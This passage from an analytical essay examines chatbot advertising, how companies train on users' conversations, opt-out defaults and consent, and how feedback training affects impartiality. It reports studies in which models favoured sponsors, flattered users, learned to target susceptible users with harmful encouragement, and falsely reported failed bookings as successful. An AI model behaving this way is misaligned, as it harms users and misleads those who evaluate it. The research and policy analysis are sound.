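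A chatbot owns no shares, so the financial stake belongs to its maker. By the judge's standard, a model would be unfit to assess its maker even if it showed no self-preference in any test, because the maker could change the next version. Applied strictly, that standard would stop every commercial chatbot from discussing AI regulation or comparing itself with a rival, which seems excessive for advice. People take advice from bank employees about the bank's accounts because they know who the employees work for and can ask elsewhere. A chatbot could likewise mention who made it and point to outside sources.

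The stricter rule makes more sense when a decision depends on a model's rating. A hospital that uses a model to score bids from chatbot companies should pick a model whose maker isn't bidding. Tests of political slant should likewise be graded by a model from a company whose models aren't being tested. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* also recommends independent review of how developers train and evaluate their models, with written reasons wherever they put engagement ahead of the user's interests.

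### Advertising

Advertising gives a chatbot's maker a stake in many more conversations. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. By October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the programme had reached 89 countries, and OpenAI had reported advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

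OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises "answer independence", meaning that adverts don't influence answers. The company labels adverts as sponsored, shows them apart from the answer, and keeps them away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not conversations. Users can avoid adverts by paying more or, on the free plan, by accepting fewer messages a day. In February, OpenAI said that it matched adverts to the current topic, past chats and earlier responses to adverts, but *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that they are matched to the current topic alone. A language model reads the chat and picks out possible adverts, but EconoTimes reports that this system runs separately from the one that writes the reply.

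Without that separation, a model can favor sponsors over users. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up models as travel assistants for a website with airline sponsors and had them choose between a sponsored flight and another at about half the price. The prompt only nudged the models toward the sponsors, but 18 of 23 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

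*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%, and for the OpenAI models it fell from 53% to zero. In another test, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, and the user said they were in financial distress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Asking for a table helps people choose between flights, but someone in financial distress could still end up with a ruinous loan if the table compares payday lenders.

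These experiments put the sponsor's wishes into the model's instructions, which OpenAI says it doesn't do, so they aren't evidence that adverts have changed ChatGPT's answers. They are a good reason to keep the advertising system separate from the model. Even with that separation, OpenAI has an interest in what people talk about, because it can show adverts in a conversation about holidays but not in one about depression. It could train ChatGPT to encourage shopping slightly more without any advertiser asking for it. OpenAI says that it optimises answers for helpfulness and that its measures of consumer trust haven't fallen, but users may keep trusting slanted answers if they can't see the slant. Outsiders could check better by sending the same questions from accounts with and without adverts, before and after a company starts advertising, and counting how often the answers recommend that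 company.

Such a check would need a baseline, because models favour some companies that haven't paid. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay from January 2026, warns that payments or an owner's bias could shape answers, but what a model learned in pretraining can shape them too. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models nearly always recommended well-known brands when the products were otherwise identical. This advantage disappeared once the products differed in quality, so a new company's best protection may be to publish clear facts about what it sells.

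## How users' conversations become training data

Users supply some of the text and ratings used to train chatbots, often without meaning to. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether sixteen-year-olds should be allowed to vote. She mentions that her daughter Maya has just turned sixteen, has epilepsy and sits on a small town's youth council. The first answer is vague, so she rephrases the question and gives the second answer a thumbs-up. On most consumer products, the company may now train on that exchange unless she has changed a setting.

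### From the chat window to the training set

The company first stores the conversation, usually with more than the user typed. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists uploaded files, the chatbot's answers, the model's "thinking steps", device details and the user's general area. The company keeps this data for anywhere from 72 hours to several years, depending on the product and the user's settings.

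Before training, companies may separate chats from the people who wrote them. Unlinking a chat from the user's account is easier than removing identifying details from the text. Anthropic says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it automatically de-links chats from the user's ID, such as an email address. Anthropic also says that it filters or obscures sensitive data, and Microsoft says that it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data from Copilot chats and blurs faces in images. OpenAI is less specific, promising in *How your data is used to improve model performance* only "steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in its training data. Meta acknowledges that its datasets may include names and other details that people provide when they use its AI features.

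None of these companies gives a figure for how often its filters miss something. A filter would probably catch the name Maya and might catch the epilepsy. It would be less likely to catch the youth council, which could be enough for a neighbour to identify her.

Companies say least about how they select conversations. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025. If each of them typed only 100 words a week, they would produce about 3.6 trillion words a year, comparable to the trillions of tokens in OpenAI's training datasets. A company with that much text can be selective, and its selection determines whose conversations are used for training. It might favour long chats, rated chats or chats about programming. Meta mentions removing duplicates and "low-quality content" from its datasets, but doesn't define low quality.

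People may then read the conversation. Google says reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, see a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. It disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors receive them. Meta says in *Privacy Matters* (2023) that people and automated tools review interactions with its AI. xAI (2025) says a limited number of authorised staff may read conversations with Grok, including to improve the model.

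After selection and any review, a company can use the conversation in three ways. The first is as example text. If a reviewer writes a better answer to the question about the voting age, the question and the new answer become an example for supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary chats can also teach a model how people talk. In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, Microsoft says its models can pick up colloquial phrases and local references from Copilot conversations.

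The thumbs-up can become preference data, and Microsoft says its models can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in aggregate. But the Bradley-Terry formula requires a comparison between two answers, and a thumbs-up rates only one. A developer could build a pair from the woman's behaviour, since she rephrased her question after the first answer and approved of the second. That inference is shaky because the second question may simply have been clearer. A developer could also treat a user's edited version of an answer as better than the original. The companies discuss ratings and written feedback on their help pages, but don't say whether rephrased questions and edits also count as ratings.

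Companies can also use conversations to test a new model, by giving it users' real questions and grading its answers. OpenAI says it uses data that business customers choose to share through its developer service to help measure model quality and inform future evaluation. It also used real conversations to estimate how often ChatGPT's answers show political bias. Testing doesn't train the model directly, but the results can influence which version the company releases.

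New disclosures have not filled many of these gaps. When a California law on training data took effect in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a document covering the law's 12 required categories. According to PYMNTS, a business news outlet, neither company named a specific dataset, and both described user data only in general terms. Users can learn that their chats may be used in training, but not how many are used or at which stage.

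### What six companies' privacy policies disclose

The most careful study of these policies is *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025). They examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links to related documents. They also opened new accounts to find the notices that users see when they sign up or change their settings. This gave them 28 documents.

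The researchers listed practices to look for, based mainly on California's privacy law, and added categories for AI training. They coded the documents by hand, and a second person checked each coder's work. They did not use language models for the coding because they considered them too unreliable.

The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy didn't mention AI training. They relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may keep and review interactions to improve its services, including AI models. In May 2025, Anthropic still trained on chats only if users had agreed. The conclusion applies to Anthropic only because it announced a new policy in August, before the study came out.

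King and colleagues report that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep chats indefinitely. They also write that every company appears to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. A company that deletes most conversations on schedule can therefore still keep a few indefinitely.

The findings on uploaded files are less clear. According to the paper's text, Amazon, Google and OpenAI may train on them, but its summary table marks Amazon and OpenAI as "not specified". Microsoft was the only company that explicitly excluded the contents of uploaded files, but according to its 2026 Copilot FAQ, it now trains on uploaded images and files after taking steps to remove identifying details. Someone who read the policy in 2025 could easily have been mistaken about what Microsoft might do with a file uploaded in 2026.

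Sensitive information is a particular problem because users give context in conversations. King and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they have HIV and how they caught it, which reveals far more than the diagnosis alone. In the documents the researchers read, only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data from chats before training.

Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google did so only if teenagers opted in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did so because they accepted users from the age of 13 and didn't mention treating teenagers' chats differently. This inference is reasonable but unproven, and the paper is inconsistent about whether teenagers can have Amazon accounts. Microsoft accepted teenagers but excluded their chats from training, while Anthropic barred under-18s without verifying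 anyone's age. OpenAI now lets parents manage the training setting on a teenager's linked account.

A privacy policy describes what a company reserves the right to do, which may be more than it does. The study is therefore strong evidence of what companies disclose but weaker evidence of what they do. The disclosures are also hard to find. The researchers needed six documents to piece together OpenAI's practices alone, and they note that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the documents that supplement it.

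### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic was unusual in asking consumers before it trained on their chats. On 28 August, it announced new terms in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) for people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, including when they used its programming tool, Claude Code. If they allowed training, Anthropic would keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. The terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed.

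Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labelled "Help improve Claude", that Anthropic had already set to "On". Anyone who clicked "Accept" without touching the switch agreed to training. Users could click "Not now" to put off the decision, at first until 28 September and later until 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. New users made their choice when they signed up.

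The change did not apply to customers on commercial terms, including businesses using Claude for Work, government and education customers, and developers who used Claude through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's and Google's.

Anthropic's two main reasons were that the data would make its systems better at detecting scams and abuse and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and that it would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. It justified the longer retention as support for model development and safety work. These reasons are plausible, since coding sessions record where a model got stuck and what finally worked. But they are reasons for wanting the data, and they would apply equally well under the old system of asking first. The new default adds data from people who don't give the switch much thought.

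Anthropic presented the update as "giving users the choice" to share their data. Users already had that choice, and the update changed what happened if they left the setting alone. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described this change in the default for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms. To its credit, Anthropic required every existing user to answer the question, whereas a company can also change a default through a policy that few people read. Whether a switch already set to "On" amounts to consent is a separate ethical question.

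### Defaults and opt-outs in late 2026

By autumn 2026, companies normally trained consumer chatbots on users' conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as collecting conversations to improve their responses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes the same pattern across many AI tools in its guide *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) and argues that people should always be able to opt out.

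The table gives the position for each of the six, based mainly on the companies' own pages. The Grok entries come from a page dated May 2025, and the Meta entries come partly from news reports.

| Product | Default for consumers | How to opt out | How long chats are kept | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Training on | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls | Until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | No training unless the organisation opts in |
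| Claude | Choice at sign-up; switch set to "On" in the 2025 pop-up | Turn off model improvement in Privacy Settings | Up to 5 years if training is on; 30 days if off | Exempt from the 2025 change |
| Gemini | Training on | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months unless changed; 72 hours if off | Separate terms; an administrator controls the settings |
| Copilot | Training on for signed-in adults, except in six countries | Turn off training on conversations, and separately on voice, under Privacy | 18 months | No training on organisational accounts |
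| Meta AI | Training on | Available in Europe and Brazil; no general opt-out elsewhere | No fixed limit | No separate rule in Meta's training disclosure |
| Grok | Training on | Turn off "Improve the model" in the data settings | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No training |

Meta is the outlier on letting users opt out. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could do so, and a year later PolitiFact reported that Americans still could not. Deleting a conversation gives them some control, because Meta told Axios that it wouldn't use deleted content for future training.

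Users also lose more features by opting out on some products than on others. A ChatGPT user who turns training off keeps her chat history. A Gemini user who turns off Keep Activity loses the record of her future chats and the connection to Google Workspace, which lets Gemini search her emails and documents. These features have no obvious connection with training, but some people will leave the setting on to keep them.

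A single opt-out setting may not cover all of a user's data. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a separate control for voice and another for the files and other context around tasks in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Companies also differ in how they treat people who use a chatbot without signing in. Microsoft doesn't train on their Copilot chats, OpenAI saves their choice in the browser, and xAI gives them no way to opt out in some regions outside the EU and UK.

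King and colleagues call the difference between consumers and businesses a "two-tiered system", in which paying customers get privacy by default. The protection depends on the type of contract, however, and people who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro still count as consumers. A lawyer who pastes a client's letter into her personal ChatGPT account has less protection by default than a colleague who uses the firm's account to get lunch ideas. Companies probably exclude business data from training because business customers would otherwise refuse to buy, and individual users have much less bargaining power.

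### What an opt-out does not reach

Suppose the woman turns training off a month after her conversation about the voting age. If the company has already trained a model on that conversation, the setting does not undo that training. Anthropic says in *How long do you store my data?* that it will leave old and new chats out of future training, but that the data stays in models it has already trained and in training runs already in progress. A model's internal numbers reflect all its training text together, so engineers cannot simply find one conversation and remove it.

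OpenAI and Microsoft promise less than Anthropic does. Both say that opting out covers new or future conversations, so it is unclear whether they may still train on older chats they haven't yet used. A careful user of either product would delete old chats as well as change the setting, though deletion may not remove every copy. If a reviewer has already read a Gemini chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity.

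Feedback is an exception to opting out, and people can trigger it by accident. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a user submits feedback to Google, it also collects her last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and content from connected apps. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years. So if the woman clicks thumbs-down because an answer about the voting age seems slanted, she may also share what she wrote about Maya's epilepsy. A company could avoid this by asking users, when they click, whether to send only the rating or the whole conversation.

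Safety review continues as well. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to train the models that its safeguards team uses to detect misuse. It keeps those conversations for up to two years and the scores from its detection systems for up to seven. Google's reviewers may read chats for safety reasons even when Keep Activity is off, and Microsoft offers no opt-out from human review. This exception is reasonable because anyone planning a fraud could otherwise turn off the review. But automated systems also flag innocent people, as Anthropic implied when it said more data would reduce such mistakes.

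Other exceptions are narrower or vaguer. OpenAI may train on what people type in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, even if they have turned training off. Google says its Gemini settings don't control its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Microsoft says that turning off training doesn't stop it from using Copilot conversations for general product improvement or advertising. Users may find it hard to tell this kind of product improvement from training.

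Only the person who typed the conversation can change these settings. Maya didn't type it, so she can't, and she may never learn that her mother mentioned her.

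## What training on user data does to impartiality

Maya's mother gave a thumbs-up to the second answer about the voting age. If the company trains on that click, similar answers become slightly more likely for everyone who asks later, including people who disagree with her. One click has little effect, but millions can bias a model if the people who click differ from the public, if they reward agreement more than accuracy, or if an organised group is trying to change the answers.

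### Whose conversations count

Suppose a chatbot has two groups of 1,000 users who all chat equally often. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second opt out of training, 400 people remain in the first and 800 in the second, so the second group supplies two thirds of the data. If its members also chat twice as much as the first group's, its share rises to 80%.

This matters only if the groups want different answers. Suppose 30% of the first group and 70% of the second prefer an answer that favours votes at sixteen. The 2,000 users are evenly split overall, but if those who didn't opt out all chat the same amount, 57% of the preferences in their data favour that answer. Under the reward formula, with β at 0.1 and a model that starts out giving both answers equally often, the trained model would give that answer about 94% of the time. If both groups had held the same mix of views, the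 opt-outs would have shrunk the data without changing the balance of views in it.

The opt-out rates in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to find. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly in 2024. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out of training, and 76.5% weren't sure. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports that 14% of participants who were asked about the opt-out had used it in earlier conversations about their feelings. If 14% of all users opted out and every one of them came from the same half of the population, that half would still supply 42% of the data. Neither study reports opt-outs by political view, so the political tilt is unknown, but at these rates it would be modest.

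Differences in who uses chatbots are probably more important. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% used chatbots. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to use them, at 49% and 50%. But 66% of adults under 30 used them, compared with 23% of those aged 65 or over, and people with upper incomes were much more likely to use them than people with lower incomes. A company that learns from its users will hear much more from the young than from the old, and the two groups may well disagree about the voting age.

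Heavy users supply more data than occasional ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used full chat histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A quarter of these people had 15 conversations or fewer, while another quarter had at least 193. A company could limit this imbalance by capping how many conversations it takes from each person.

Some subjects may also be missing from the training data even when it includes other conversations from the people who raise them. OpenAI doesn't train on ChatGPT's temporary chats, for example, and people may choose those for the subjects they find most sensitive.

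People who never use chatbots supply no conversations for training, and their needs can differ from those of users. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, surveyed 230 Americans and found that people who rarely or never used chatbots were 60% more likely than regular users to rank caring for others among their most important tasks. A chatbot that learns only from its users may improve at writing code but stay poor at helping someone arrange care for a parent. It would then favor existing users, even if it were politically balanced.

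### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI had been training the model with several reward signals, which scored answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the model's memory of past chats and its training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and didn't say how much of the problem came from the clicks.

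The automated tests before release generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked their ratings and habits, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company released the version based on the users' approval, despite the testers' doubts, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

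A larger A/B test might not have helped, because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up clicks, which it had just trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the test.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good, and to let volunteers try some new versions early.

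In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery people come to regret, such as praise for a bad business plan. It would probably do less to discourage political flattery, because someone can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that always agrees with them.

### How strongly people reward agreement

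OpenAI's account fits a common explanation of sycophancy, that people prefer to hear they are right and models learn this from their ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong that preference is. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used a model to grade how much each answer in three sets of human ratings agreed with the user. The table shows how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

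| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference is weak. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. Agreement is also often correct, for example when a user says that Austria lets sixteen-year-olds vote.

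The last column is more worrying. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, people on Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer far more often, while the five-country panel slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The questions and the instructions to raters differed between datasets, so differences between the raters may not fully explain the contrast. But Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a commercial chatbot, because its raters are ordinary users.

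Even a weak preference can affect training. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 possible answers flatter the user, but 15 of the 20 highest-scoring answers do. Training that favours the top answers will make the model more flattering, even if most raters don't generally prefer flattery.

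Sycophancy also comes from other parts of training, which may contribute more than ratings do. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models after each stage of training. Before training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues add that blaming preferences places responsibility on users, although developers choose the example answers and the rest of the data.

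That is good evidence about the ordinary stages of training, but the study didn't cover a live product that keeps learning from its users' clicks. The GPT-4o update suggests that those clicks can make an existing tendency worse. Training a model to sound friendly can also do this, without any clicks. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief.

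### Models that learned whom to flatter

Unlike most paid raters, a user may have spent an hour telling the model about herself before she rates an answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model could learn from such users' feedback. They started with a small, safety-trained Llama 3 model and had other models play its users and rate its answers. Their training method, KTO, learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up clicks directly.

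In one setting, users asked political questions that gave away their opinions. The model already tended to agree with them, and it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. When only 2% of users rated encouragement highly and the rest preferred sensible advice, the model learned to recognise the 2% from what they revealed about themselves and encouraged only them.

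A company could easily miss this, because a model trained with 2% of users susceptible scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but it backfired when the chatbot's task was to book tickets. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and adding the filter led it to talk people out of the trip instead.

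The simulated users approved of harmful answers because the researchers had designed them to. The experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people give them. The models and training method are also old now. The GPT-4o update a few months later showed that ratings from real users could contribute to flattery, but not that the model had targeted particular users.

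Later research has found that models can treat users differently without further training, though the effect is milder. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, 14 models became 7 percentage points more likely, on average, to agree when they shouldn't have. Chatbots that remember their users may receive similar information in every conversation. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

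### Why agreeing with everyone is partial

A chatbot that agrees with every user can look balanced on average. Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents of lowering the voting age to 16 ask whether the change is a good idea. An answer scores +1 if it argues for the change, −1 if it argues against it, and 0 if it is balanced. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would average 0, the same as one that gives everyone a balanced answer. Averaging the scores without their signs distinguishes the two, because the agreeable chatbot then averages 1 and the balanced one still averages 0.

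A flattering model's account of the dispute depends on who is asking, so in that respect it is partial in every conversation, even though it treats its users alike by agreeing with all of them. Similarly, a judge who privately told both the landlord and the tenant that they were in the right would not have given either of them an impartial hearing.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. If a landlord and a tenant each ask about the same quarrel, both may come away surer of themselves without having heard the other's case. Yang and colleagues cite research linking sycophantic chatbots to more extreme attitudes and overconfidence, so answers slanted in opposite directions may push people apart instead of cancelling out.

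Sycophancy may also change who supplies the ratings. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who noticed sycophancy stopped talking to the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. If they also stop rating its conversation, a larger share of those ratings will come from people who like flattery, and the next version may flatter more.

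### Deliberate influence by organised groups

A party, company or government could try to move a model toward its views by organising people to supply ratings or text. Williams and colleagues mention strategic feedback as one reason user ratings can mislead a developer, though they didn't test it. Waight and colleagues found state-scripted news in Chinese training text, which shows that coordinated writing can reach a model, whether or not anyone wrote it for that purpose.

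Companies can look for coordinated activity and discount it, but they have to decide what counts as coordinated. A trade union might ask its members to report answers they find unfair, and the members might do so sincerely. If a company discounted their reports but kept those from an employers' association, it would introduce the kind of slant it was trying to prevent. Rules against fake accounts are easier to apply evenly than rules about motives.

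### What users notice that paid raters miss

User data can also make a model more impartial. A small panel of paid raters may never see a question about Nepal's monarchy, or may not notice that the answer is unfair to one side, whereas Nepalese users probably would. Paid raters also don't represent the public well. Zhou and colleagues report that only 5% of online crowdworkers in the US had never used a chatbot, at a time when 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT.

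OpenAI says that real-world use helps it find problems that its tests miss. For example, it recognised the fault in the GPT-4o update within days of the release, partly from what users told it, though user feedback had probably also helped to cause the fault.

The effect on impartiality depends on how the company uses the feedback. If a thumbs-down prompts someone to compare the answer with the answer to a mirrored request, the comparison can reveal a slant that nobody had thought to test for. The company can then write better training examples, which keeps much of the benefit of user data without training the model to maximize clicks.

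### Reweighting, mixed panels and leaving politics out

The simplest remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to count some people's data more than others'. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the data. In the opt-out example, the first group has half the population and a third of the data, so its weight is 1.5. The second group's is 0.75, and the two groups then count equally. The cost in precision is small:

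effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,200² / 1,350 ≈ 1,067

The 1,200 remaining people are thus about as informative as 1,067 people with equal weights.

However, a company can reweight data this way only if it knows which group each person belongs to, and users may not want it to record their politics. Reweighting also assumes that the people who stayed resemble those who left. If the most privacy-minded members of a group opt out and hold different views from the rest, giving the rest more weight won't restore the missing views. Reweighting can't help people who supply no data, which is why Zhou and colleagues want developers to seek out non-users. It also doesn't reduce sycophancy if every group likes to hear agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest addressing sycophancy by balancing the data by type of claim, so that cases where the user needs correcting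 don't mostly reward agreement.

A mixed panel of paid raters can deal with more of these problems. A company can recruit people who don't use chatbots to judge other people's conversations, and flattery appeals less to raters when it is aimed at someone else. The Community Alignment results are encouraging, although they don't prove that the mix of raters made the difference. Panels cost money, and they see far fewer questions than users ask. Raters who judge real chats also have to read what someone else wrote in private.

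Replacing the panel with an automated judge would be cheaper, but it can bring the problem back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down.

A company could also leave ratings on political topics out of training. It would probably lose little data. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to get election information in October, or roughly one chatbot user in six. But many political questions aren't about elections, and someone has to decide whether a question about rent or school meals counts. A company that decided this inconsistently would keep its users' biases out of training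 on some disputes but not others.

Excluding political ratings from training also wouldn't stop a model from learning to flatter on other subjects. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful habits often carried over from one setting to another, so a model that learns to praise every poem may also learn to praise every opinion. The exclusion therefore works best if the company also limits how much clicks count on other subjects. The company should still read political complaints, since a thumbs-down from someone who found an answer about the voting age unfair is useful even if no model trains on it.

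## The ethics of training on people's conversations

Even if a company fixed all these biases, it would still have to justify using the conversations. Maya's mother asked about the voting age and, in passing, told the company that her daughter has epilepsy. Whether the company may train on that depends on what the training achieves, whether she agreed to it, whether the information was hers to give, and what she gets in return.

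### The companies' case

Companies argue that training on real conversations makes models better at what people need. OpenAI, for example, says that shared content makes its models more accurate and better at solving users' specific problems. Published experiments support the general claim. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports better scores on all four standard tests after researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, even though nobody had rated the answers and many of the chats were messy. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found gains from a method that learns from people's chat histories and written feedback.

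Conversations also help with safety. OpenAI used about 1.3 million of them, with identifying details removed, to predict how often new models would misbehave after release, for example by lying about the tools they had used. All came from users who allowed their data to be used to improve models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted the trend in errors 92% of the time, and models didn't detect they were being tested. This benefit is real, but it comes from testing on conversations, not training on them. Access to conversations also gives the companies an advantage over their critics, since OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see such private data.

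Running a chatbot is expensive and most people pay nothing for it, so letting the company train on their chats could be a fair exchange.

These are good reasons to want the data, but weaker reasons to take it by default. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for explicit consent, so the experiment with 14,000 conversations shows what a company could achieve by asking first. The argument about cost doesn't explain why subscribers to ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro face the same kind of default as free users. In many countries, free users of ChatGPT also see adverts, so OpenAI already earns money from their use.

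### Consent under an opt-out default

Doctors and researchers usually treat consent as valid only if a person has the relevant information, understands it, has a real choice and can change her mind later. An opt-out default meets most of these conditions poorly.

Companies disclose that they may train on chats, but not how likely a stranger is to read them. King and colleagues cite a news investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifiable information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

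It is harder to defend the claim that users understand what they are agreeing to. In Grosse and Ebert's survey of regular chatbot users in the UK, only about one in seven knew that they could opt out of training. People who don't know that a setting exists haven't consented to training by leaving it unchanged.

A real choice requires an acceptable alternative. Many Meta AI users have no general way to opt out of having their conversations used for training, and other leading chatbots also train on conversations by default.

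Defaults also change what people choose when they do see the question. Bellman, Johnson and Lohse (2001), in *To Opt-In or Opt-Out? It Depends on the Question*, asked people online whether they would accept notices about further health surveys. About 48% accepted when they had to tick a box to get the notices, and about 96% when they had to tick a box to refuse them. If a chatbot's users behaved the same way, about 480 of every 1,000 would be in the training data only because of how the company designed the form, and the company couldn't tell which users they were.

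Defaults also affect people's choices when much more is at stake. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change. In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies and found that defaults had a large effect on average, though its size varied a great deal. None of this research tested a chatbot's training setting. The effect there could be larger, because so few people know about the setting, or smaller among people who care strongly about privacy.

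Every setting needs a default, as defenders of opt-out defaults can point out, and some defaults are easy to justify. Automatic enrolment in a pension mostly benefits the employee, who would probably choose it after thinking it over. A default that allows training, however, mostly benefits the company. Because nobody knows whether informed users would agree to it, the company that profits from their agreement shouldn't get to assume it.

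A company can also ask users to choose without setting a default. Anthropic came close in 2025 with its compulsory pop-up, but it set the switch to "On" in advance. If it had shown two equally prominent buttons with neither selected, it would have lost only the data of people who would rather not share it.

### Withdrawal and unlearning

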